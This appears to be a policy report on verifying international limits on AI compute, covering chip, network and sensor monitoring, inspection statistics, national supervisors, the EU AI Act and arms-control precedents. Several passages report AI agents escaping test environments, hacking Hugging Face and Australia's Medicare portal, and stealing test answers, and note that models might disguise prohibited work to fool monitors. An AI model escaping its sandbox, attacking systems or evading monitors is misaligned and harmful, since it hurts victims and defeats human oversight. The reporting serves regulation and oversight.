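| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Secure chips and keys | Which code and model ran | Basic versions exist; not secure against a hostile state | Low if logs stay confidential | Chip security, cryptography |
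| Network taps | Vetted devices on cables between chips | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Designs | Medium to high | Network and machine-learning engineers |
| Sensors and repeated computations | Power meters, saved data, a trusted cluster | Whether declared work is real and accounts for all the computing | Laboratory tests | High, because inspectors handle models and data | Machine-learning engineers, statisticians |
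| Limits on data connections | Changes to cabling, physical monitoring | That chips cannot easily join a large training run | Small changes to existing technology | Medium, with no access to code | Network technicians |
| On-site inspection | Entry, chip lists, cameras | Where chips are and whether they are on | Ready | High | Modest for counting, high for reading code |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Inconsistent accounts | Ready | High for staff | Interviewers who know AI |
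| Whistleblower programmes | A safe channel and legal protection | Specific tips | Ready once the law is in place | Low | Lawyers, investigators |
| National intelligence | Satellites, informants, intercepted messages | Leads on hidden sites | In use | High, and secret | An intelligence service |

#### Inside the chip

On-chip checks would build on two existing security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia already offers, encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip produce a signed statement of what code it is running. With more development, a chip could also keep a protected log of its activities, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declaration without seeing the model.

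This could leave a smaller margin of error than any other method, but each side has to trust the hardware. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on a log from an American-designed chip, and American officials would have as little reason to rely on one from a Huawei chip. One possible answer is to scan a finished chip and compare its physical layout with the published design, to show that nobody has added a backdoor. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems. Owners might also have to replace chips that are too insecure, at tens of thousands of dollars each.

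#### On the network

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so a device on the cables between them can collect evidence of what they are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture and process this traffic for later checks. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a larger body of data, and any change to the data changes the code. Inspectors could therefore check an operator's records against the fingerprints without storing all the traffic. The device is still a schematic design. It would supply raw evidence, and someone would still have to determine whether that evidence matches the declared work and whether the work follows the rules.

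A cheaper approach is to make large training runs impractical. MIRI's survey describes doing this by putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough for a chatbot, which sends out only text, but it hinders training across groups, which requires exchanging huge updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full update at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than two days to leave the group. A single group of 128 H100s working alone would need over seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

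The survey considers this method especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It suits text better than video, which needs far more capacity. Better compression of updates would weaken it, so technicians would have to tighten the limit from time to time. A country with a few competent network engineers could probably still manage it, unlike the other technical methods.

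#### Repeating part of the work

An operator could also prove its account of a training run by letting inspectors repeat some of it. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose intervals at random, rerun them from the saved copy with the declared data and code, and check whether they arrive at the next copy. If the operator misreported 5% of the intervals, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat 0.6% of the computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish the checks in about two days.

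The cluster is hard to build because both sides have to be sure that it runs the computation correctly and does not leak the model. Nobody has yet built one that two rival states trust. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors need to tell harmless differences from false declarations. DiFR, a method that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, made progress on this for inference by comparing a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random numbers. From about 300 tokens of output, it could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. The method can show that declared outputs are genuine, but it cannot show that no other work took place.

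To rule out other work, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40% of full speed. If inspectors could account for only 90%, the other 10% would be just enough to break the 10^24 cap. To enforce the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models, they would need to account for 99%. With 100,000 chips, the required shares rise to 99% and 99.9%. Inspectors would need extremely good estimates of how much work a given amount of electricity represents, which Baker and colleagues also treat as an open research problem.

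Sensors may get better at recognising directly what type of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include the most important case, training hidden within work declared as inference. However, they come from laboratory equipment, and monitoring under a treaty would need to work across thousands of chips run by an operator that knows how the sensors work and may be trying to fool them.

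According to MIRI's survey, simple measurements such as power use would probably not be enough against a determined state, though temporary access to an operator's code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or AI models themselves, might disguise prohibited work as permitted work to fool software that classifies it automatically, much as people now trick the filters on chatbots.

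#### People and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes need little technology, and a state could start one within months of passing a law. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation. If each of them has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that someone reports it is about 87% with 100 people but only 18% with 10. A government breaking the treaty itself could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest. A protected channel to another country or an international body would therefore matter more than a domestic hotline.

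Interviews have a similar weakness, because they fail when people lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's permission, using satellites, informants and intercepted messages. Few countries can do this well, and smaller states would have to take the word of an ally. The results are also hard to share, since an agency that shows its evidence may reveal its sources and methods, and other parties may not believe an accusation without evidence.

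*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that a developer with a small secret data centre would also want to use larger clusters. Under an agreement, those clusters would probably be known and monitored, so good checks there would at least limit what the secret site could achieve.

### Random inspections

Inspectors do not need to examine every rack. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks and 10 of them are doing prohibited work. If inspectors examine n racks at random and every check is conclusive, the chance that they miss all 10 is roughly

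(1 − n/1,000)^10

This falls to 5% when n is about 260. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the size of the violation. If 100 racks were breaking the rules, about 29 checks would be enough, but if only one were, it would take 950.

Inspectors also have less time when racks are more powerful. If each rack holds 32 H100s, 10 racks would need about 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could spread their 260 checks at about three a day. A newer rack might hold 72 chips, each worth 2.3 H100s. Ten of those racks could reach the same total in about 17 days, and inspectors would need to do about 15 checks a day. An operator could also move the work between racks to avoid a visit, unless inspectors can freeze the records of every rack before announcing which ones they will examine.

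No method of checking use is conclusive yet. If a check catches a real violation only half the time, the number of checks needed rises from 260 to about 520. False alarms cause more political trouble than missed violations. With a false alarm rate of just 1%, 260 checks that caught every real violation would find on average 2.6 violations and raise 2.6 false alarms. The same number of checks at an honest data centre would still produce two or three false accusations. The agency would need a second, slower test before it accused anyone, and enough specialists to run it.

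### Physical access in place of technology

MIRI's survey concludes that most verification methods need years of research, but is optimistic because greater access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that inspectors working beside laboratory and data centre staff, with the right to question them and examine the equipment, could make it "extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed".

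Most designers of AI agreements seem to share some of this confidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include short-notice inspections, while only four rely on mechanisms inside the chips.

The claim is convincing for inventory. Inspectors can check chips against a list of serial numbers without needing chips that report their own location, and a camera can show whether anyone has carried chips out of the building. Inspectors can also confirm that a hall has no power or that its network cables are missing. A government willing to accept such visits could begin almost immediately.

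Physical access is a weaker substitute for technology when chips are running. An inspector standing next to a rack learns very little about the computation inside it. To learn more, the inspector has to see the code, the data and perhaps the model, all of which the owner wants to protect. The weights of a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars. In a commercial data centre, the same racks may also hold bank and hospital records unrelated to AI training. Physical access can therefore replace technology only if the owner is willing to trust the inspector, and the American and Chinese governments each have good reason to suspect that the other's inspectors would include spies.

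To limit these dangers, Baker and colleagues recommend methods that keep data confidential, strict limits on what taps and sensors can record, and a focus on large-scale computing so that smaller users keep their privacy. Some monitoring devices could also switch chips off, which would give whoever controlled them great power over another country's economy, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. MIRI's survey describes a more distant possibility, in which an AI system that both sides trust would examine the secret material and report only whether that material follows the rules. Both sides would need confidence in the AI system, which evaluators cannot yet provide.

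More capable AI also makes the monitoring equipment harder to protect. A state could look for flaws in taps, sensors and chip security using models like those that solved AISI's Zero Energy test, so designs that seemed safe in 2025 need to be tested again.

A government may also object to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, even if they steal nothing. Most of the chips are in the United States, where the Trump administration has rejected global control of AI in principle. Countries that host data centres for foreign companies face a different legal problem. Malaysia, for example, can give inspectors the right to enter a building, but an American company may own the chips, and a customer in a third country may hold the code.

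Permanent inspection would also take many skilled people. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five staff, so two posts at each of the 60 largest data centres would require about 600 inspectors. That is several times AISI's technical staff, and those sites hold only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Governments could reduce the number of inspectors needed by limiting data connections first, since a technician can check a cable much faster than an engineer can check a training run.

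## Setting up a national supervisor

Each country needs its own supervisory authority with power over the people who build and use AI, because foreign inspectors can count chips and read code but cannot fine a company or take it to court.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the Framework Convention obliges each party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. The party must ensure that these bodies act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. These duties are firmer than most in the Convention because they are not qualified by "where appropriate". A government could quickly meet the first requirement by designating its data protection authority, but it would fail the second unless it also provided money and staff.

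The explanatory report makes the duty easier to meet. In it, the Council of Europe notes that all parties already have bodies that protect human rights in various sectors, and suggests reviewing those first. A party may expand or reassign their functions, or create something new. Supervisors need only "functional" independence, meaning enough distance from the officials and politicians under scrutiny, and oversight functions embedded in a government body can qualify. A unit inside a digital ministry might therefore count, even if the same minister is trying to attract AI companies. A unit in the welfare ministry that reviewed the ministry's own fraud detector would be harder to defend.

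Article 26(2) also limits the supervisor to overseeing the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a state has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies, as Ukraine has, its supervisor checks those measures, even if they turn out to be modest.

Relying on existing bodies makes sense for human rights. A data protection authority already knows how to inspect a company's records, and an equality body knows how to recognise discrimination, though each might need a few technical staff. But most countries have no comparable body that could take on the supervision of frontier models.

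### What a supervisor needs

| Need | What it is for | Can a small state buy, borrow or share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Authority over named activities and companies | No, but it can copy another country's law |
| Power to demand documents and model access | Seeing what the developer sees | No, but several states can make a joint demand |
| Incident reports | Early warning | Share, by agreement with other regulators |
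| Technical staff | Understanding the answers | Buy, borrow or share most of them |
| Secure facilities | Protecting models and test results | Rent or share |
| Penalties | Giving companies a reason to cooperate | No, but a bloc of states can threaten larger ones |
| Courts | Upholding orders and fines | No, though states can set up a regional court |

Most of what a state must provide for itself costs little money. A statute is inexpensive, but a parliament has to pass it and a government has to use it against companies it may want to please. Specialists are expensive but much easier to share. A team of five would cost $1.75 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 for each technical employee. Ten countries sharing that team would pay $175,000 each, though they would have to agree on whose case comes first.

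Each country would still need two or three people of its own who could tell the shared team what to look for and defend the team's findings in court.

### The European Union's experience

The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the Convention, and it has far more money and legal experience than most future parties. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. It also provides that only the EU should join, not its 27 member states, at least while the EU can get enough votes in the parties' conference. The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will therefore probably have to come from the 19 that are not in the EU.

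Under the AI Act, national authorities mostly supervise uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Malta therefore needs officials who can examine a bank's credit-scoring software, but it doesn't need to test frontier models.

Even this lighter task has many parts. *The AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, counts 88 national responsibilities, 18 of which concern setting up the system. By 2 August 2025, every EU country had to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems, and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments, found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

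Progress after the deadline was slow, even though the task consists largely of choosing an agency and EU governments are among the best funded in the world. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. By 17 June, more than ten months after the deadline, nine countries had named both authorities, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute.

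Lack of money can hardly explain this, since Germany missed the deadline too. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, describes a German draft law that would give the main role to the existing Federal Network Agency and leave financial firms to the financial regulator. The government first had to consult the federal states and industry associations, then take the bill through the legislature. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that countries also had to adopt rules on fines by the same date. Without such rules, an authority may be unable to punish anyone who refuses to answer its questions.

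#### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's rules on high-risk systems are broad, so companies were waiting for harmonised standards, which turn a requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed the Commission's original target of April 2025.

MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that in September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, still opposed delaying the Act but stressed that standards must be ready and national authorities in place. Neither condition was met. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also banned AI that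 generates sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The delay could leave a gap in how the EU carries out the Convention. If enough signatories ratified in December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. For the next eight months the EU would have to protect people from unfair welfare or hiring software mainly through its data protection and discrimination laws. Those laws are strong, and the Convention allows parties to rely on them, so the EU might well comply. A country with weaker laws would find the same delay harder to defend.

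#### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to a reply Virkkunen gave the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 recipients, according to a Chinese legal commentary (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The safety unit therefore has little more than one specialist to read each developer's answers.

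Outside experts add some capacity. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists who advise both the AI Office and national authorities. Other regions could share scarce experts in the same way, but the EU's panel started late. The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during that year, but the Commission did not announce the appointments until 1 June 2026, ten months into it.

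Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). A fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a developer with sales of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion, many times the cost of the AI Office.

### The dispute over research

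The first test of these powers concerns two incidents that became public in summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the office has been asking developers whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December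 or January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months without having any obligations to the AI Office. Huxiu attributes this to the drafters' view of a model as a product that a company builds and then sells.

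However, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Stanciuc mentions another route, treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The facts of the Hugging Face case may also help the Commission, because the agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption fits that model much less well than the stronger, unreleased model they also ran on.

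The Act's research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face.

The Framework Convention is clearer on this point. Its research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, and a test in which an agent broke into a hospital's records would probably be one of them. Yet the EU implements the Convention only through its own law. If a court decided that the AI Act does not cover internal tests, the EU might have to rely on data protection law or amend the Act to meet the Convention's requirements.

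Incident reporting depends on the same dispute. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has published a form for this, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

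### California, New York and Illinois

In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

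All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider far too narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

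Arnold and Llerena apply the fourth category to the Hugging Face breach. The models stole the answers to their test, which might be deception or just a determined attempt to finish the task. The test measured hacking skill, so its designers had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. An official would need a detailed investigation, which is supposed to follow the report, to decide whether the conditions were met.

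The states differ more in timing and enforcement. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). This is a sensible way to get expertise that a state government lacks, since the developer pays, but the auditor then depends on the developer for its income.

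California's emergency services office receives incident reports, and its attorney general handles fines. New York's law sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, which has long supervised companies much richer than itself. Neither state has a testing institute like AISI. Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions. They also note that some of the laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about their internal use of AI. Incident reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

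The state laws go further than the EU's in regulating how models are developed. According to Huxiu, Illinois explicitly regulates development, and California counts the computation used for retraining when it decides which models its law covers. The EU's AI Office has staff and can impose heavy fines, but its authority over internal tests is uncertain. The states have a better claim to regulate development but little capacity to investigate it.

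If the United States ratified the Framework Convention, it could cite these laws as part of its compliance. Article 33 also lets a federal country reserve the right to leave some matters to its constituent states. On those matters, the federal government would only have to inform the states of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

### The breach Australia learned of by email

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI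 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

The government knew nothing until 10 September, 84 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account, sets out the sequence:

- **Mid-August:** OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident.
- **10 September:** It sent five paragraphs to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare.
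- **11 September:** Someone read the email. Staff checked the inbox once a day.
- **15 September:** Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency.
- **22 September:** It contacted OpenAI for details for the first time.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and nearly four more to report it. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach. The government was also slow, taking 12 days to ask OpenAI a question. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

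A rule like New York's would have helped only a little. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, it would have heard in mid-August, more than three weeks sooner. It would still have heard nothing for the first eight weeks, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. Under the American definition of an incident, the company might not have had to report at all.

Better monitoring by the victim can shorten this silence. Hugging Face detected its own intruder and announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. But a victim sees only its own network, so it cannot tell which test the agent escaped from or whether the agent has attacked others. That information is in the developer's records, and an Australian regulator has no easy way to search a company's servers in California.

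Some of the remedies are cheap. Any government can give the main developers a contact point that is staffed around the clock, and tell its agencies to pass on developers' messages within hours. A small state could also ask to see other regulators' reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with foreign authorities that sign a confidentiality agreement. A country like Australia would have to negotiate the agreement but would spend very little money, though the arrangement would help only with incidents that companies must report to the EU.

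### Regulators in poorer countries

Poorer countries depend on company disclosure at least as much and often have less bargaining power. Few have tried to regulate a frontier developer, so the best evidence comes from their disputes with technology companies over personal data.

In 2023 Kenya's data protection authority told Worldcoin, a project Sam Altman co-founded, to stop scanning people's eyes in return for cryptocurrency. The scanning continued until the government suspended it in August, after hundreds of thousands of Kenyans had signed up. In May 2025, after a civil society group sued, the High Court ruled that the project had collected the data unlawfully and ordered it deleted. Kenya had a law, a regulator and an independent court, and all three eventually worked. But the regulator's first order had little effect by itself, and the ruling came 21 months after the suspension, by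 which time an AI model might be obsolete.

Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, after investigating for more than three years how the company handled Nigerians' data. Meta told the court it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services stayed. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, many of whom use Meta's services to run small businesses, so leaving would have hurt the company too. Malawi or Togo could pass the same law and hire equally good lawyers, but Meta would lose less by leaving a smaller market.

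Brazil, a richer country with a similar population, got results sooner. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta did not comply. Meta suspended some AI features in Brazil and then agreed to a compliance plan, and the authority lifted the order at the end of August. The fine was trivial for Meta, which suggests that access to Brazilian users mattered more.

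Meta had many users in both countries, but a frontier developer may have no office, staff or assets in a poor country, and may earn very little there. The regulator's main means of enforcement would be to block the service, which would hurt local students and businesses more than the company. A block would also do nothing about an agent that escaped from a test abroad.

Staff are the other constraint. A low-income country could hire several officials for the salary of one American technical worker, but its best engineers can increasingly work remotely for foreign companies. It seems more realistic for such a country to train a few people in its data protection or telecommunications authority and use evaluations published by others than to build a separate AI agency.

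The Framework Convention offers little help with this. Article 25 encourages parties to assist states that have not joined, but the explanatory report says such support does "not necessarily imply financial assistance". States that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the Convention enters into force.

Poorer countries could gain more by acting together than alone. A demand from the African Union would carry far more weight with a developer than one from Malawi, and members could share a panel of experts as EU countries do. But agreeing on common rules takes time. The African Union adopted its convention on cyber security and personal data in 2014, and it took nine years to collect the 15 ratifications needed for it to enter into force.

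## Reporting, inspection and response between states

A national supervisor can fine a company, but it is unlikely to tell other countries that its own government is breaking a treaty. Those countries have to learn of the breach from reports, inspections or spies, and then decide how to respond.

### A missing supervisor under the Framework Convention

A country could join the Framework Convention and never name the AI oversight body that Article 26 requires. Article 24 gives it two years to send a first report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined. If the Convention took effect for the country on 1 April 2027, the other parties might hear nothing official until spring 2029. The report must describe how the country applies the Convention to public authorities and companies. The Conference chooses the format, and if it required each country to name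 its AI oversight body and give the number of staff, the gap would be hard to hide.

The Conference might also be slow to meet, because Article 23 sets no timetable, as the Council of Europe's explanatory report notes. The Secretary General can call a meeting only if the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks for one. The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force, so a single party could hold out for weak rules.

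At a meeting, the parties could question the country, seek expert advice, hear from campaign groups and recommend that it set up a supervisor. The country would have to consider the recommendation in good faith but could reject it. The Conference cannot send inspectors or impose fines. It can consider limiting a member state's participation only if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for a serious violation of its basic principles. The Council expelled Russia on those grounds in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, but failing to set up an AI supervisor would be far too minor a breach to justify expulsion.

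Another party could raise a dispute under Article 29, which requires both sides to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can take it to the Conference, an arbitrator or a court only if both agree. General treaty law adds little to this. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows the other parties, if unanimous, to suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, but suspension would release that state from the duty it had failed to carry out.

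The stronger remedies come from outside the Convention, through two European courts that have no jurisdiction over Canada or Japan. Someone in a Council of Europe country who lost welfare payments because of a biased algorithm could apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The Court could award compensation, although the case would be about the payments and not the missing supervisor. Within the EU, the Commission can sue a government that fails to name its AI Act authorities, and the Court of Justice can eventually impose fines.

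### Who would inspect and who would judge

The stricter drafts would let foreign officials collect evidence themselves. MIRI's agreement would create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to run the monitoring. Only Council members would fund the regular budget, so poorer parties would not have to pay for the inspectors.

A country that suspected a violation would first notify the suspected party, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. The country could also immediately request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to admit the team, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving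 it.

Even these deadlines may be too long. A site with 10,000 H100s can pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in about three days, so a violator could finish training before its explanation was due. With 1,000 chips it would need about a month, which leaves time for an inspection visit.

To prevent harassment, each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If one tip in ten is correct, 20 inspections have about an 88% chance of catching at least one violation. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. A host could delay an inspection by withholding approval, so the technical body would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

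The Council acts by consensus, and the effect of a deadlock depends on the decision. A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so either inspector can stop it. A challenge inspection needs both governments' approval, so either government can block it. The technical body can order a pause if a run that has already started shows worrying capabilities, but either government can veto the order. The agreement would therefore restrict training that developers declare more tightly than secret training in the United States or China.

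Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two governments do their own verification, with full access to the technical body's data. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese site, American intelligence could still investigate from outside. Other parties would not have the same right to the raw data and would have to decide whom to believe.

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its obligations. China and Russia voted against. Under MIRI's rule, China's vote alone would have prevented the finding. The superintelligence treaty's majority voting would keep a single state from blocking a finding, but the United States and China are less likely to join a body that can outvote them.

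Scholefield and colleagues would leave most of this work to their network of AI safety institutes, which would test models during development with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit security and governance, and an international institution might inspect data centres to reduce suspicion between states.

Their paper's abstract gives the network authority to pause development, but under the detailed recommendations, governments would have to ensure that a developer stopped if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The proposal has no voting rule for cases in which the institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. In that case, only the American institute could run those tests on American models, and the other institutes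 would have to accept its results. If a British institute still objected, the US government would decide whether to stop the American developer.

### Three arms-control regimes

Three weapons treaties show what inspection can achieve with different amounts of money and legal power. The costs and staff numbers are approximate.

| Regime | Yearly cost | Inspectors | Strongest tool | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
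| Nuclear safeguards | Over €150 million | 280 | Short-notice visits and samples, including at undeclared places under the Additional Protocol | Exposed a false North Korean declaration in 1992; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | €80 million for the whole organisation | Over 100 | Challenge inspection anywhere in a party's territory | Confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023; no challenge inspection so far |
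| Biological Weapons Convention | $2 million | None | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Did not stop a huge secret Soviet programme |

#### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that none of it goes missing. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. It can cover this much with 280 inspectors because the cameras and seals monitor the material between visits.

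For years IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while the government ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement now in force in roughly 140 states. It requires states to declare much more, such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.

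Inspections at short notice are of limited use if inspectors cannot visit undeclared sites. Saudi Arabia's proposed nuclear deal with the United States would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Inspections under an AI agreement with the same terms would not find a secret data centre.

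Inspectors also have access only as long as the state allows it. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem early but could not stop it.

#### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the Council is deadlocked, which is the opposite of MIRI's rule.

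No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and may face a demand to open its own sites to inspection. After chemical attacks in Syria, states relied on fact-finding missions and other investigations, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The power to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violators, but nobody can measure how much. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused, unless officials could trigger inspections without a government accusing another.

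#### A ban without inspectors

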